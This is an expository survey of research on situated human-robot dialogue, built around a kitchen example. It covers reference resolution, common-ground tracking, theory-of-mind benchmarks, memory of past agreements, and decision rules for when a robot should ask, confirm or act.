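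A wizard-controlled robot has a weakness as a source of training data, because the wizard usually sees and understands more than the robot will. Suppose a wizard brings Ana the right mug because he saw her glance at it. A robot that cannot track her eyes cannot learn from that choice. One remedy is to limit what the wizard perceives. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) cites a study that did this to create a robot tutor, and another in which robots trained on a wizard's choices later engaged children in play.

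Believing that a partner is a machine can change how people talk. Branigan and colleagues reported in 2011 that people reused their partner's words more when they thought the partner was a computer, even though its scripted replies were the same either way. The partner's ability also matters. In CerealBar, leaders wrote instructions averaging 12.3 words to human followers and 8.5 to an automated one, and used about half as many different words with the automated one. Suhr and colleagues hadn't told the leaders which kind of partner they had, but the leaders said they could easily tell. They were probably reacting more to the follower getting stuck behind objects and ignoring instructions than to the belief that it was a machine.

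The remaining option is to record people using a working system, as Bohus and colleagues did. Their 21 participants completed 85 sessions, totaling almost 14 hours. People often spoke in fragments such as "Like this?", and they talked to themselves, so the assistant had to work out which remarks needed an answer. But people adapt to the system they are recorded with, as Ana does to her robot. This assistant misrecognized about one word in five and ran on GPT-4o models that are now well out of date. The study used open-source assistant software, so others can install a new model and record again.

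A cheaper option is to have a language model help write the dialogues, as *IRWOZ 2.0* (2026) does for industrial robots, where recordings are scarce. This can produce plausible requests, but not the surprising things real people do, such as talking to themselves.

### Does the task need a partner?

Some tasks look like collaboration but don't require it. If every recorded kitchen has one dirty mug beside an empty sink, an agent can wash the mug without listening to anyone. A simple test is to retrain the agent without the dialogue or the scene in its input and see whether its scores fall.

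CerealBar passes the dialogue half of this test. Without the instructions, the model's share of the available points fell from 18.1% to 4.6%, and it ended with the right cards selected 16% of the time instead of 58%. In the Minecraft corpus, the scene matters too. Human judges rated 25% of a model's Architect messages as fully correct when it had information about the blocks, and 14% when it had only the conversation. They rated 89% of people's own messages as fully correct. On the Builder's side, the model in *Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020) predicted moves better when it also had the Builder's past actions and viewpoint.

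The TEACh result was less clear. Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out the next stretch of a recorded session, and the table gives the share of stretches it completed.

| Model input | Rooms seen in training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and images | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Images without dialogue | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Dialogue without images | 0.8% | 2.0% |

In familiar rooms, removing the dialogue did not hurt the model's performance. Either the next step was clear from the scene alone, or the model was too weak to use the dialogue. With success rates this low, the second explanation is more likely, and Padmakumar and colleagues also concluded that the model was getting little from the language. Removing the dialogue is an informative test only for a model that does well with all its inputs. Another check would be to show people the scene without the dialogue and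 ask what they would do next.

Even a large drop shows only that the agent needs the words. CerealBar's followers never reply, so its result doesn't measure the value of conversation. To test whether conversation helps, a designer can keep the words but remove the live partner, for example by giving the agent the whole transcript at the start. Clark and Krych did something similar with taped Lego instructions, and builders made far more errors.

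Two agents can also score well on a joint task without holding a conversation. For TEACh, Padmakumar and colleagues wrote a pair of rule-based agents. The Commander sends strings of commands such as "Forward Forward TurnRight", along with screen coordinates to click, and the Follower executes them. Neither agent understands English, but the pair made coffee in 55% of attempts and completed 24% of tasks overall, though it never made breakfast. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that success was close to zero when researchers paired a trained Follower with a simple Commander that passed on the next step in words. A designer who looked only at completed tasks would prefer the first pair, even though Ana would have to give its Follower movement commands and screen coordinates to work with it.

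## Working out which object a person means

When Ana says "pass me the other one", her robot has to work out which mug she means, a task researchers call reference resolution. The robot lists the objects it detects in front of it and scores how well each one matches her words. It then adjusts the scores for where she points and looks, what the two of them have already talked about, and what she can see from where she stands. A detection error is especially harmful because the later steps cannot pick a mug that is missing from the list.

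### Narrowing the list with rules

*Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2016) describes many of these steps as rules for Rosie, a robot arm that moves foam blocks around a table. Rosie uses the form of a phrase to decide where to look. For "it", Rosie searches only the objects in the current stretch of conversation. For "this cylinder", Rosie also searches objects that someone has recently pointed at or used, and for "the cylinder", it searches everything the camera detects.

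Rosie then removes candidates that have the wrong colour, size or shape, that are in the wrong place relative to another object the speaker named, or that cannot take part in the requested action. If several remain, it prefers those in the current conversation, then those that recently had attention. If there is still a tie, it asks the speaker. For an indefinite phrase such as "a cylinder", any match will do, so it picks one at random.

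Mohan and colleagues tested Rosie on 25 instructions while adding distracting objects to the table. A version that relied on appearance alone asked more questions as the table filled up. Versions that also remembered which objects had recently had attention asked the same number regardless of crowding. Every version eventually got every reference right because the instructor answered its questions. The instructions were tailored to Rosie's abilities, so the test shows that memory reduces the number of questions it asks, but not that it could handle ordinary kitchen talk.

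An older robot arm called Trisk could handle objects and instructions that changed while it was moving. In an example from *Object Schemas for Responsive Robotic Language Use* (Hsiao, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2008), a person asked Trisk to group a green block and a red apple. Trisk reached for the apple, the person remarked that the apple was heavy, and Trisk moved the block instead. It could do this because it kept a running record for each object, which the camera, the planner and the language system all updated. Camera noise sometimes created a record for an object that did not exist, which often made Trisk's plans or language understanding fail.

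Rosie's rules would not determine which blue mug Ana is asking for, because both are in the robot's view, the arm can pass either, and neither has come up in conversation. None of the rules depends on what the speaker can see.

### Weighing the evidence

Rules of this kind also either keep an object or eliminate it. If the camera records mug A as purple under the kitchen light, the word "blue" eliminates it permanently. A robot that uses probabilities can lower mug A's score and still choose it based on other evidence.

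Let *r* be a candidate object, *u* the words, and *c* everything else the robot knows about the situation, including the earlier conversation and the speaker's view. Bayes' rule gives

P(*r* | *u*, *c*) = P(*u* | *r*, *c*) P(*r* | *c*) / Σ P(*u* | *r*′, *c*) P(*r*′ | *c*),

where the sum runs over all the candidates *r*′. The prior, P(*r* | *c*), is the chance that Ana wants *r* before she says anything. The likelihood, P(*u* | *r*, *c*), is the chance that she would choose these words if she wanted *r*.

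Here is the mug scene with invented numbers. Ana has shown no preference, so each blue mug has a prior of 0.5. If she wants mug A, which is in plain sight, "the other one" is a natural thing to say, and its likelihood is 0.9. If she wants mug B, which she cannot see, she would probably mention the box, so the likelihood is 0.1. Then

P(A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

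A robot that ignores what Ana can see has no reason to give the mugs different likelihoods. If both likelihoods are 0.9, the probability that she means a given mug stays at 0.5, even with a better camera.

Suppose Ana also glances to her left, towards mug A. If the chance of that glance is 0.6 when she wants A and 0.2 when she wants B, the robot multiplies these into the likelihoods, and the probability that she wants A rises to about 0.96. Multiplying assumes that, for a given mug, her choice of words doesn't depend on where she looks. That is often false, since people who point can just say "that one".

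If Ana put mug B behind the box herself, its likelihood might be 0.6 instead of 0.1. Without the glance, the probability that she means mug A then falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot may do better to ask.

Realistic likelihoods are hard to get. One family of models, Rational Speech Acts, calculates them by simulating a speaker who chooses words to help a listener. In Ana's view, only mug A fits "the other one", so a helpful speaker would use the phrase for A, not B.

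### What vision-language models take from a conversation

A vision-language model does all this in one step. It receives a picture, an instruction and perhaps the earlier conversation, and returns a box around the object it has chosen. It doesn't output priors and likelihoods that researchers could inspect, so they change its input to find out what it relies on.

Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, did this with JAG-D, a benchmark of 480 Japanese instructions to a robot, 248 clear and 232 ambiguous. Each comes with a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a short conversation and a box around the correct object. Some instructions are ambiguous because of the scene, such as "pass me the mug" when there are two. Others are ambiguous because of the wording, as when the speaker says "it" or omits the object, which is common in Japanese. Language models wrote the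 instructions and conversations, and two native speakers checked and corrected them.

Qwen3-VL, a small open model, chose the right object 63.5% of the time from the instruction alone and 79.0% with the conversation. The researchers then altered the conversation. The table shows the average overlap between the model's box and the correct one, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, where 1 is a perfect match.

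| What the model received with the instruction | Ambiguous instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.641 | 0.787 |
| Robot's turns only | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| Turns in random order | 0.612 | 0.774 |
| Last two turns | 0.599 | 0.787 |
| First two turns | 0.467 | 0.786 |
| No conversation | 0.361 | 0.794 |
| Empty acknowledgements of the same length | 0.349 | 0.791 |

Replacing the real conversation with acknowledgements cut overlap on ambiguous instructions from 0.641 to 0.349, about the same as with no conversation. Overlap on clear instructions hardly changed. So the model was using the conversation when the instruction left something out. Even with the full conversation, overlap on ambiguous instructions could not get near 1, because in 58 of those cases the conversation doesn't settle which object the speaker means.

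However, a model can use the content of a conversation without following how it develops. Shuffling the turns lowered the score by only 0.029, and using the robot's turns alone worked nearly as well as using the whole conversation. In a sample conversation from the benchmark, the robot mentions a black electronic device and then calls it rectangular, and the person asks for "the rectangular item". A model can find that object by collecting descriptions in any order. But if Ana says "the blue one" and then "no, the other one", the model needs to know the order to tell which mug she means.

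The conversation raised accuracy by 60 percentage points when the speaker had not mentioned the object, but by only 7 when the scene held several objects of the same kind. When asked whether an instruction was ambiguous, Qwen3-VL flagged nearly all the instructions with pronouns but only a third of those where the scene held several objects of the same kind. Its rate on these cases ranged from 7% to 57% depending on the prompt, so it may reflect the wording of the question as much as the model's vision.

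Stronger models also miss candidates. In *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) asked 18 models to list every object that an ambiguous request could still mean after each turn of a conversation. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed objects that are correct with the share of correct objects that are listed. When several objects were still possible, two versions of GPT-5.6 tied for the best score at 0.65, whereas human annotators agreed with one another at about 0.94. Qwen3.5 27B was the most accurate model when only one object remained, at 82%, but it scored 0.44 when there were several, partly because it listed too few objects at the first turn.

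A robot with a short list like this may not recognise that it needs to ask. Inadumi and colleagues told larger open models to identify the kind of object, list every match and then remove the ones the conversation rules out, which helped the models find 4 to 10 percentage points more of the correct objects. Rosie works in a similar way. The test used still pictures without pointing or gaze, so it leaves out much of the evidence Ana gives.

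### When the robot and the person see different things

Ana's hidden mug is an example of perceptual mismatch, in which two partners share a scene but perceive different things in it. A robot may also detect an object without recognising what it is.

*Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (Chai, She and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that could work out which object a person meant even when it couldn't identify the object itself. The robot made one graph of the objects the person mentioned and how they were arranged, made another of what its camera detected, and looked for the best match between them. If the person mentioned a blue can behind a car, the robot could connect the phrase to a blue object behind the car without knowing it was a can.

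In the experiment, 24 people each sat with the robot at tables of ten everyday objects and taught it secret names for six of them. The researchers controlled how many objects the robot could not recognise and whether it responded briefly, with phrases like "Got it", or also described what it perceived, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". In both cases, the robot pointed at the object it had identified. A task ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot went three minutes without learning anything.

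| Robot's replies | Objects it could not recognise | Dialogues the person believed complete | Names correct in those dialogues, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10% or 30% | 17 of 24 | 3.5 |
| Descriptive | 10% or 30% | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |
| Brief | 60% or 90% | 14 of 24 | 2.4 |
| Descriptive | 60% or 90% | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |

People were far more likely to think they had succeeded with the robot that gave brief replies, even when it had learned fewer than half the names. On a crowded table, people could miss a mistake after a pointing hand and "Got it" that they would have noticed after "the orange bottle is Eric."

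Honesty only partly explains the descriptive robot's low completion rate. Its descriptions also brought new objects into the conversation, which made its software lose track of what the person was referring to more often. The researchers repeated the unfinished tasks with a hidden person correcting the robot's language processing. In the repeats that people believed complete, the descriptive robot learned an average of 4.5 names and the brief robot 3.3 when most objects were unrecognisable. When the robots could recognise most objects, describing them made little difference. These averages come from small groups, but they suggest that a robot should say more about what it perceives when it perceives poorly.

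The same idea works when the robot describes the object. In *Collaborative Models for Referring Expression Generation in Situated Dialogue* (Fang, Doering and Chai, 2014), a program led its partner to an object through several small descriptions, learning from the partner's responses. It outperformed older single-description methods by 21%.

Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* that language models have made robots much better at handling the different names people give to objects, but argue that what a person wants done still depends on the situation. "It's dark in here" may be a request for the lamp in the evening and for open curtains in the morning. In their study of 32 people, working with the robot felt least effortful when it understood correctly and simply acted. When it acted on a misunderstanding, people had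 to find and fix the mistake themselves, and they welcomed spoken confirmation when mistakes would be serious.

### Settling on short names

When two people keep referring to the same object, they shorten their descriptions, as the tangram directors did before settling on "the ice skater". Psychologists call the pair's temporary agreement about how to view the object a conceptual pact. The partners can then easily tell which object a description refers to, but anyone else will find it hard.

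Some vision-language models do poorly even with the first description. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) tested six models that score how well a text matches an image. Given the opening message from real tangram games, they picked the right figure out of twelve between 15% and 39% of the time, compared with about 77–80% for people. A simple program that searched the web for pictures matching the message and compared their shapes with the figures did as well as the best of the six. None of these models can hold a conversation, so the results are weak evidence of what chat models could do over several rounds.

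*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated reference with a live partner, using a text version of the tangram task with pictures of baskets. A director described twelve baskets over four rounds, and a matcher put them in order. People and GPT-5.2 played in all four combinations of roles. Pairs of people gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy with each round and used about 75 fewer words. Pairs of models lost about 5 points a round, and the number of words they used did not reliably change.

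Accuracy fell most, by 15 points a round, when the model directed and a person matched, even though the model's descriptions shrank about as fast as people's did. Shorter descriptions only help if the partner knows what they refer to. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick, which may have hurt its performance.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones and colleagues tried a simpler game in which the matcher guessed without replying and both players then saw the answer. Pairs of people and pairs of models both improved over 50 rounds and grew more consistent in their wording, but pairs of one person and one model did poorly. The researchers then told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep shortening its descriptions. Its human partners did better than with the standard prompt and took it for a person 59% of the time, but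 pairs of people were still more accurate and reused more of each other's words.

Researchers can also train models to shorten their messages. Zeng and colleagues describe 2025 work by Hua and colleagues that shortened a language model's messages by up to 26% in a text-only game. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains models in simulated games between a speaker and a listener, using both the listener's success and the cost of the message.

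None of this establishes common ground, because two copies of a model may choose the same words without having agreed on anything. Keysar's objection to the early experiments applies here too, and changing the partner can address it. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared word reuse in pairs of models that had played together and in artificial pairs that had not. The overlap was just as high in the artificial pairs, so the models' shared wording came from common habits. Pairs of people did not show this pattern.

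In the kitchen, a newcomer would be a good test of whether the robot keeps track of who shares a name for an object. Suppose Ana and the robot have come to call a chipped bowl "the moon", and Ben walks in to help. If the robot asks Ben to fetch "the moon", it has learned the name but not who shares it.

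## Keeping track of what both partners know

A robot that asks Ben to fetch "the moon" has stored a name without storing who agreed to it. It also needs to track who knows each fact about the kitchen. Suppose Ana and the robot have both seen a blue mug on the counter. While Ana stirs the soup with her back turned, Ben moves the mug to a shelf, and the robot sees him do it. A robot with a single record of the kitchen would update the mug's position but have no reason to tell Ana, who would still reach for the mug on the counter.

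The robot needs three records: what it knows itself, what it thinks Ana believes, and what the two of them take as settled.

| Event | What the robot knows | What it thinks Ana believes | What both take as settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben moves the mug behind Ana's back | On the shelf | On the counter | On the counter, which the robot knows is out of date |
| The robot says, "The mug's on the shelf now" | On the shelf | Uncertain, since she may not have heard | Nothing new yet |
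| Ana nods | On the shelf | On the shelf | On the shelf |
| Ana turns away | On the shelf | On the shelf | On the shelf |

Turning away doesn't change any of the entries, but it changes how the robot should record the next event. If Ben moves the mug again, the robot should update only its own record.

The second and third records can also differ, for example if the robot saw Ana notice Ben's reflection in the window but Ana didn't realise the robot had seen this. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses K_a(φ) to mean "agent *a* knows fact φ". If R is the robot and A is Ana, the first record holds the facts for which K_R(φ) is true, and the second holds those for which K_R(K_A(φ)) is true. In theory, common ground requires this nesting to continue forever. People accept a nod as enough, and Juneja and colleagues stop at three levels because they consider deeper ones hard even for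 people. Their definition also counts a fact as known once an agent has received it in a message, so Ana counts as knowing about the shelf as soon as the robot speaks, whether or not she nods.

### Rules for updating the record

A nod can serve as an acknowledgement, one of Traum's seven grounding acts, which Zhang and colleagues list. A short exchange about the mug could use all seven. The robot initiates ("The mug's on the shelf now"), continues ("behind the flour") and requests acknowledgement ("OK?"). Ana acknowledges with a nod, or requests repair ("Which shelf?"), and the robot repairs ("The top one"). If Ben puts the mug back in the meantime, the robot cancels. What the robot said enters the shared record only when Ana acknowledges it, so the second row of the table adds nothing to that record.

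A designer can inspect such rules and see why the robot believes Ana knows something. But the rules work only if the robot recognises which act has occurred. "Okay" may accept what the robot said or open a new topic, and Ana may have been nodding at Ben. A robot's movements can also unintentionally change what Ana takes as settled. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which people kept revising their idea of what a robot understood based on how it moved, whether or not they read the movements correctly.

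### Estimating what the partner has seen

A robot can also infer what Ana probably believes from what she could have seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two maps of the objects in a home, one for its own beliefs and one for the person's. When the person is on camera, the program checks which way her hips and shoulders face, because head direction is hard to judge across a room. It then adds to her map every object in her view that isn't blocked by a wall. When she has been out of sight, it estimates her route between the two places where it saw her and adds the objects she would have passed.

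In the simulated test, a person leaves a tidy house, comes back to find most objects in new places, and walks through it with the robot following. The robot's map of the person's beliefs was wrong by an average of 0.36 metres per object. The map had up to 0.25 metres of error even when nothing had moved, which Kolb and colleagues attributed to the simulator. Perfect object detection and tracking didn't reduce the error.

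The simulated person, however, noticed everything in view and updated her beliefs by the same procedure as the robot. A real Ana can look straight at a shelf while thinking about the soup and not notice what is there. The test therefore shows that the geometry works, but gives little evidence about attention. Kolb and colleagues also ran the program on a real robot, but only as a demonstration. Ana's map changes only with what she could have seen, so the robot would need another rule for things it has told her.

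With an explicit map, the robot can easily compare the two maps, list the objects Ana is wrong about, and ask a language model which of them matter for what she is about to do. When the robot asked about one object at a time, 77% of its warnings were relevant, but it gave only 41% of the warnings the person needed. When it asked about the whole list at once, 56% of its warnings were relevant and it gave 86% of those needed.

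### Asking players what they believe

To check a program's estimates of a person's beliefs, you have to ask the person. In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) asked players about their beliefs during 100 two-player games of Minecraft. The players had to make a particular block by mining and combining others, and each had only part of the recipe and some of the tools. Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered three questions. The questions came in pairs, so while one player said what they were making, the other said what they thought their partner was making.

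Bara and colleagues then trained small neural networks to take one player's place and predict the other's answers from the chat, the first player's video and the first player's part of the recipe. The table shows the best scores next to the share of question pairs on which the human players agreed. These are different measures, so only the pattern is comparable.

| Question | Human players' agreement | Best model's F1 |
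|---|---|---|
| Has your partner made this yet? | About 80% throughout | 0.54 |
| Does your partner know how to make it? | Rose during the game | 0.49 |
| What is your partner making now? | About 12% at the start, over 60% by the end | 0.09 |

People got better at the last question as they played, but the model did poorly throughout. It had 21 possible answers and only about 60 games to learn from. Human players also found it hard to infer a goal from half-finished actions. When partners disagreed about what one of them was making, they had usually exchanged fewer messages beforehand.

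For finished tasks, the best model used video alone, and adding the chat made it worse. Finished blocks stay in view, so players have little need to talk about them. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) used the same games and added the problem of working out the pair's full plan.

### Telling "said" from "agreed"

Rules like Traum's can use a trained classifier to recognise the acts. Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, built one from recordings of the Weights Task, in which groups of three learn the weight of one coloured block at the start and use a balance scale to work out the weights of the other four.

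The program keeps three lists. The first holds open questions, and it starts with 25 because each of the five blocks could have any of five weights. The second holds propositions that have some evidence behind them, and the third holds facts that the whole group accepts. The program adds a proposition to the second list when someone states it and moves it to the third when it is accepted. In one recording, a participant put the red and blue blocks on opposite sides of the scale and said they looked "fairly equal". Another answered, "yeah, I suppose." That makes "red equals blue" a fact. Because the group already knew that the red block weighed 10 grams, another rule adds the fact that the blue block weighs 10 grams too.

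The classifier used words, tone of voice, gestures and actions to distinguish statements, acceptances and doubts, and reached an F1 of 0.61. It mostly confused statements with acceptances. For example, it labeled "yeah they're together" as an acceptance when the speaker was making a new claim.

Khebour and colleagues scored each of the program's lists by doubling the number of propositions it shared with the correct list and dividing by the combined length of the two. Averaged over the ten groups, the score was 0.43 for facts, but 0.89 when facts and evidence counted as one list. The program usually had the right propositions but often couldn't tell whether the group had agreed on them. The 0.89 overstates the program's ability, because human annotators had supplied the content of each utterance. When the classifier's only input was words, the score for facts fell to 0.30, although it rose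 in four of the ten groups. People differ in how they combine talk and action to communicate.

Part of the difficulty comes from the task. Annotators agreed only moderately on the labels, and the recordings contained just 61 acceptances to learn from. The method also requires a designer to list every possible proposition in advance, which is feasible for five blocks and a scale but not for a kitchen. The program treats one person's "yeah" as agreement by all three, so it would miss a third member who silently disagreed. Khebour and colleagues suggest keeping separate lists for each speaker. *TRACE: Real-Time Multimodal Common Ground Tracking in Situated Collaborative Dialogues* (2025) describes a successor that follows the Weights Task live. This TRACE is unrelated to Bingham's tangram test of the same name.

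### Leaving the record to a large model

A designer can also skip the separate record and put the whole conversation and the camera pictures into a large model's context window (everything it can take into account at once), leaving the model to infer who knows what. Nobody has to list propositions in advance, and the exact words stay available until the window fills up. But the model may treat information that two people could share as information they do share.

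*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) tested this with recordings of two people whose maps differ slightly, as one guides the other along a route. One map may show two parked vans and the other only one, so both people can say "the parked van" and mean different vans. For each of 13,077 references to landmarks, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B had to decide whether the two people meant the same landmark at that point in the conversation. The table shows how often it was right.

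| What the model received | They meant the same one | Not yet settled | They meant different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Conversation and both maps | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| Conversation and the map of the person being guided | 87% | 42% | 26% |

The maps raised overall accuracy because most pairs meant the same landmark, but they also made the model more likely to assume agreement before it existed. Describing the maps in words had much the same effect, so the images themselves were not the cause. In the kitchen, a model with this bias would see the mug in plain view and conclude that Ana had noticed it. Another model in the same family became more cautious when it saw the maps, so the bias isn't universal. All five models had at most 12 billion parameters, and they followed the conversations without being able to ask questions.

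Juneja and colleagues tested seven larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, as agents in simulated homes. The agents, usually two or three to a team, could enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. On the hard half of the tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about one another's knowledge, but none completed the same task in all three attempts. Their success rates on single attempts ranged from 3% to 8%.

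Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models can report what a partner knows but can't reliably use it. They kept only tasks that agents could finish when everyone knew everything, so the difficulty did come from splitting the information. But the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3.2 and a third model had failed. The first two were among the seven models tested, so the way the tasks were written partly caused the low scores. On the standard half, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39% of attempts but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, the reverse of the pattern they describe.

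*MindPower* (2025) is closer to the example of Ana's mug. A model watches a video of someone with a false belief and has to plan how to help. The dataset has 590 examples, according to *MindHelper* (2026).

### How a wrong record shows

If the robot doesn't record that Ana already knows about the shelf, it will tell her again. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, measured this in pairs of language-model agents that shared household tasks in a simulator. Of the objects the speaker mentioned, they took the share that the listener had not seen, then subtracted the same share for all the objects the speaker had seen. In an invented example, the robot has seen ten objects and Ana has missed four of them. If one of the five objects the robot mentions is new to her, the score is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the robot favours objects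 she has already seen.

Silent pairs of agents finished 71% of tasks, pairs whose messages each used up a turn finished 53%, and pairs whose messages took no turn finished 41%. The agents scored about −0.09 when messages used up a turn and −0.23 when they didn't, in which case they sent nearly identical status reports over and over. Talking did stop them from choosing the same action at the same moment, but about two thirds of the objects they mentioned were ones neither agent had seen. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may well invent fewer objects.

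A stale record sends the robot to the counter for a mug that Ana has already washed and put away. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, studied pairs of simulated agents that could not talk and learned about the home only from what they saw themselves. Letting an agent see what its partner was doing whenever they shared a room reduced wasted effort for all four language models tested. Letting the two merge their records of where objects were cut the time needed by up to 25%, with little change in success. (Asking the agents to predict the partner's next action usually lowered success.)

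The weakest model did worst when it received the merged records without seeing its partner. The updates did not include their source, so an object appeared somewhere else and the agent had to infer that its partner had moved it. A robot's record should probably include how and when it learned each fact.

A third mistake is to assume that a silent partner knows what it needs to know. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. One agent, for example, opened a fridge and told none of the partners whose success depended on it. In seven more, an agent shared a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess.

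### Across days and people

A person's silence causes more trouble when the robot remembers it as agreement. For example, a robot might suggest on Monday that the knives should go in the top drawer, while Ana is busy cooking and doesn't reply. On Thursday, the robot moves the knives there because it remembers her as having agreed.

The best evidence on this comes from text-based assistants. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches. In one version of each scenario the user accepts, and in the other the user moves on without answering. When the occasion comes up again in a later session, the assistant should act if the user accepted and ask if the user didn't. It gets credit for a scenario only if it handles both versions correctly.

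Four small commercial and open models managed this in 3% to 14% of cases when given the full history. Software that condenses past conversations into stored memories did little better, with a best score of 23%. Some of these programs lost the user's reaction when they wrote the memory, and in other cases the reaction was available but the model did not use it. Storing more could make things worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to one system's memory, the share of ignored proposals it carried out rose from 26% to 53%.

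Adding information about whether the user had accepted each proposal raised one model's score from 7% to 41% and another's from 9% to 34%, though a third stayed near zero. Chen and colleagues also built an add-on that records this status and checks it before any consequential action, and it improved every setup they tried. The add-on plays the same role across sessions weeks apart that Traum's acknowledgement plays within a conversation.

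Agreements can also have limits, as when Ana accepts the new drawer only while her nephew is visiting. In at most 43% of cases, the models applied such an agreement where it held and asked where it didn't.

Of the 34 earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, none tested whether an agent acts only on agreements from past sessions that still hold, and two tested whether it keeps track of what an absent person missed. A household robot needs both abilities. For example, if Ana and the robot agree on where to keep the knives while Ben is away, the robot needs to remember that Ben doesn't know where to find them.

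## Deciding whether to ask, confirm or act

Even with a good record of who knows what, the robot cannot always tell what a person means. When Ana holds up the white mug and says "pass me the other one", the robot can hand her a blue mug or ask which one she means. A question interrupts her, but a wrong guess may cause her more trouble.

Let *p* be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *Q* the cost of a question. The robot should act when

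(1 − *p*) × *C* < *Q*

and ask otherwise. Suppose a question costs Ana 1, the wrong mug costs her 8 and a spill of hot liquid costs her 30 (all invented numbers). A robot that allows for what she can see is 0.9 certain that she means mug A. If the mugs are empty, acting costs 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on average, which is less than 1, so the robot passes her mug A. If a wrong guess could spill hot stock, acting costs 0.1 × 30 = 3.0, so it asks. A robot that ignores her view is only 0.5 certain. Acting would then cost it 4 or 15, so it asks in both cases and interrupts her once more than it needed to.

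By the same rule, the robot should act when *p* is above 1 − *Q*/*C*, which is 0.875 for the empty mugs and about 0.967 for the hot ones. If Ana also glances towards mug A, the robot's certainty rises to about 0.96. That is enough for it to act when the mugs are empty, but it should still ask when they are hot.

The robot can also announce its choice ("the blue one by the kettle") while it reaches, which gives Ana a chance to stop it. Suppose the penalty to her is 0.3 for hearing the announcement and 1 for each correction, and she catches three mistakes in four. The table shows the average penalty for each option.

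| | 0.9 certain, empty mugs | 0.9 certain, hot stock | 0.5 certain, empty mugs | 0.5 certain, hot stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Announce and act | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.68 | 4.43 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Announcing has the lowest loss when the robot is fairly sure and a mistake would be mild, but it only works if Ana is paying attention. If she catches no mistakes, announcing has a loss of 1.1 in the first column, which is higher than the loss for acting silently.

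The rule also assumes that Ana's answer is always correct. If she is distracted and answers wrongly one time in ten, and the robot follows her answer, the expected loss from asking about the hot mug is 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4, which is worse than acting on the robot's first guess.

### Where the certainty comes from

The rule works only if *p* matches how often the robot is right. If *p* is 0.9 but the robot is right only 80% of the time, passing the empty mug has an average loss of 1.6, and the robot should have asked.

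A language model's own probabilities are a poor measure of confidence if the robot uses them directly. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a longer description of the same action tends to score lower. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. Its method, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and asks the model for the letter of the right one. Every answer is a single letter, so length no longer matters.

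The probabilities of the letters can still be too high or too low. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of practice scenes with known answers. Let *f*(*y*) be the probability the model gives to option *y*. Each practice scene gets a score of 1 − *f*(correct option), so a high score means that the model gave little weight to the right answer. The designer picks an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the *N* scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off *q* is the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with

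*f*(*y*) ≥ 1 − *q*.

If one option remains, the robot acts, and if several do, it asks the person to choose among them.

For example, suppose that in nine practice scenes the model gave the right answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With ε = 0.2, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.4. If the model assigns 0.55 to mug A and 0.42 to mug B, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model assigns them 0.7 and 0.25, the robot passes mug A.

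The method guarantees that the list contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the model's probabilities are poor. A poor model produces longer lists, so the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenes, and their robots needed 10–24% less help than robots using other methods.

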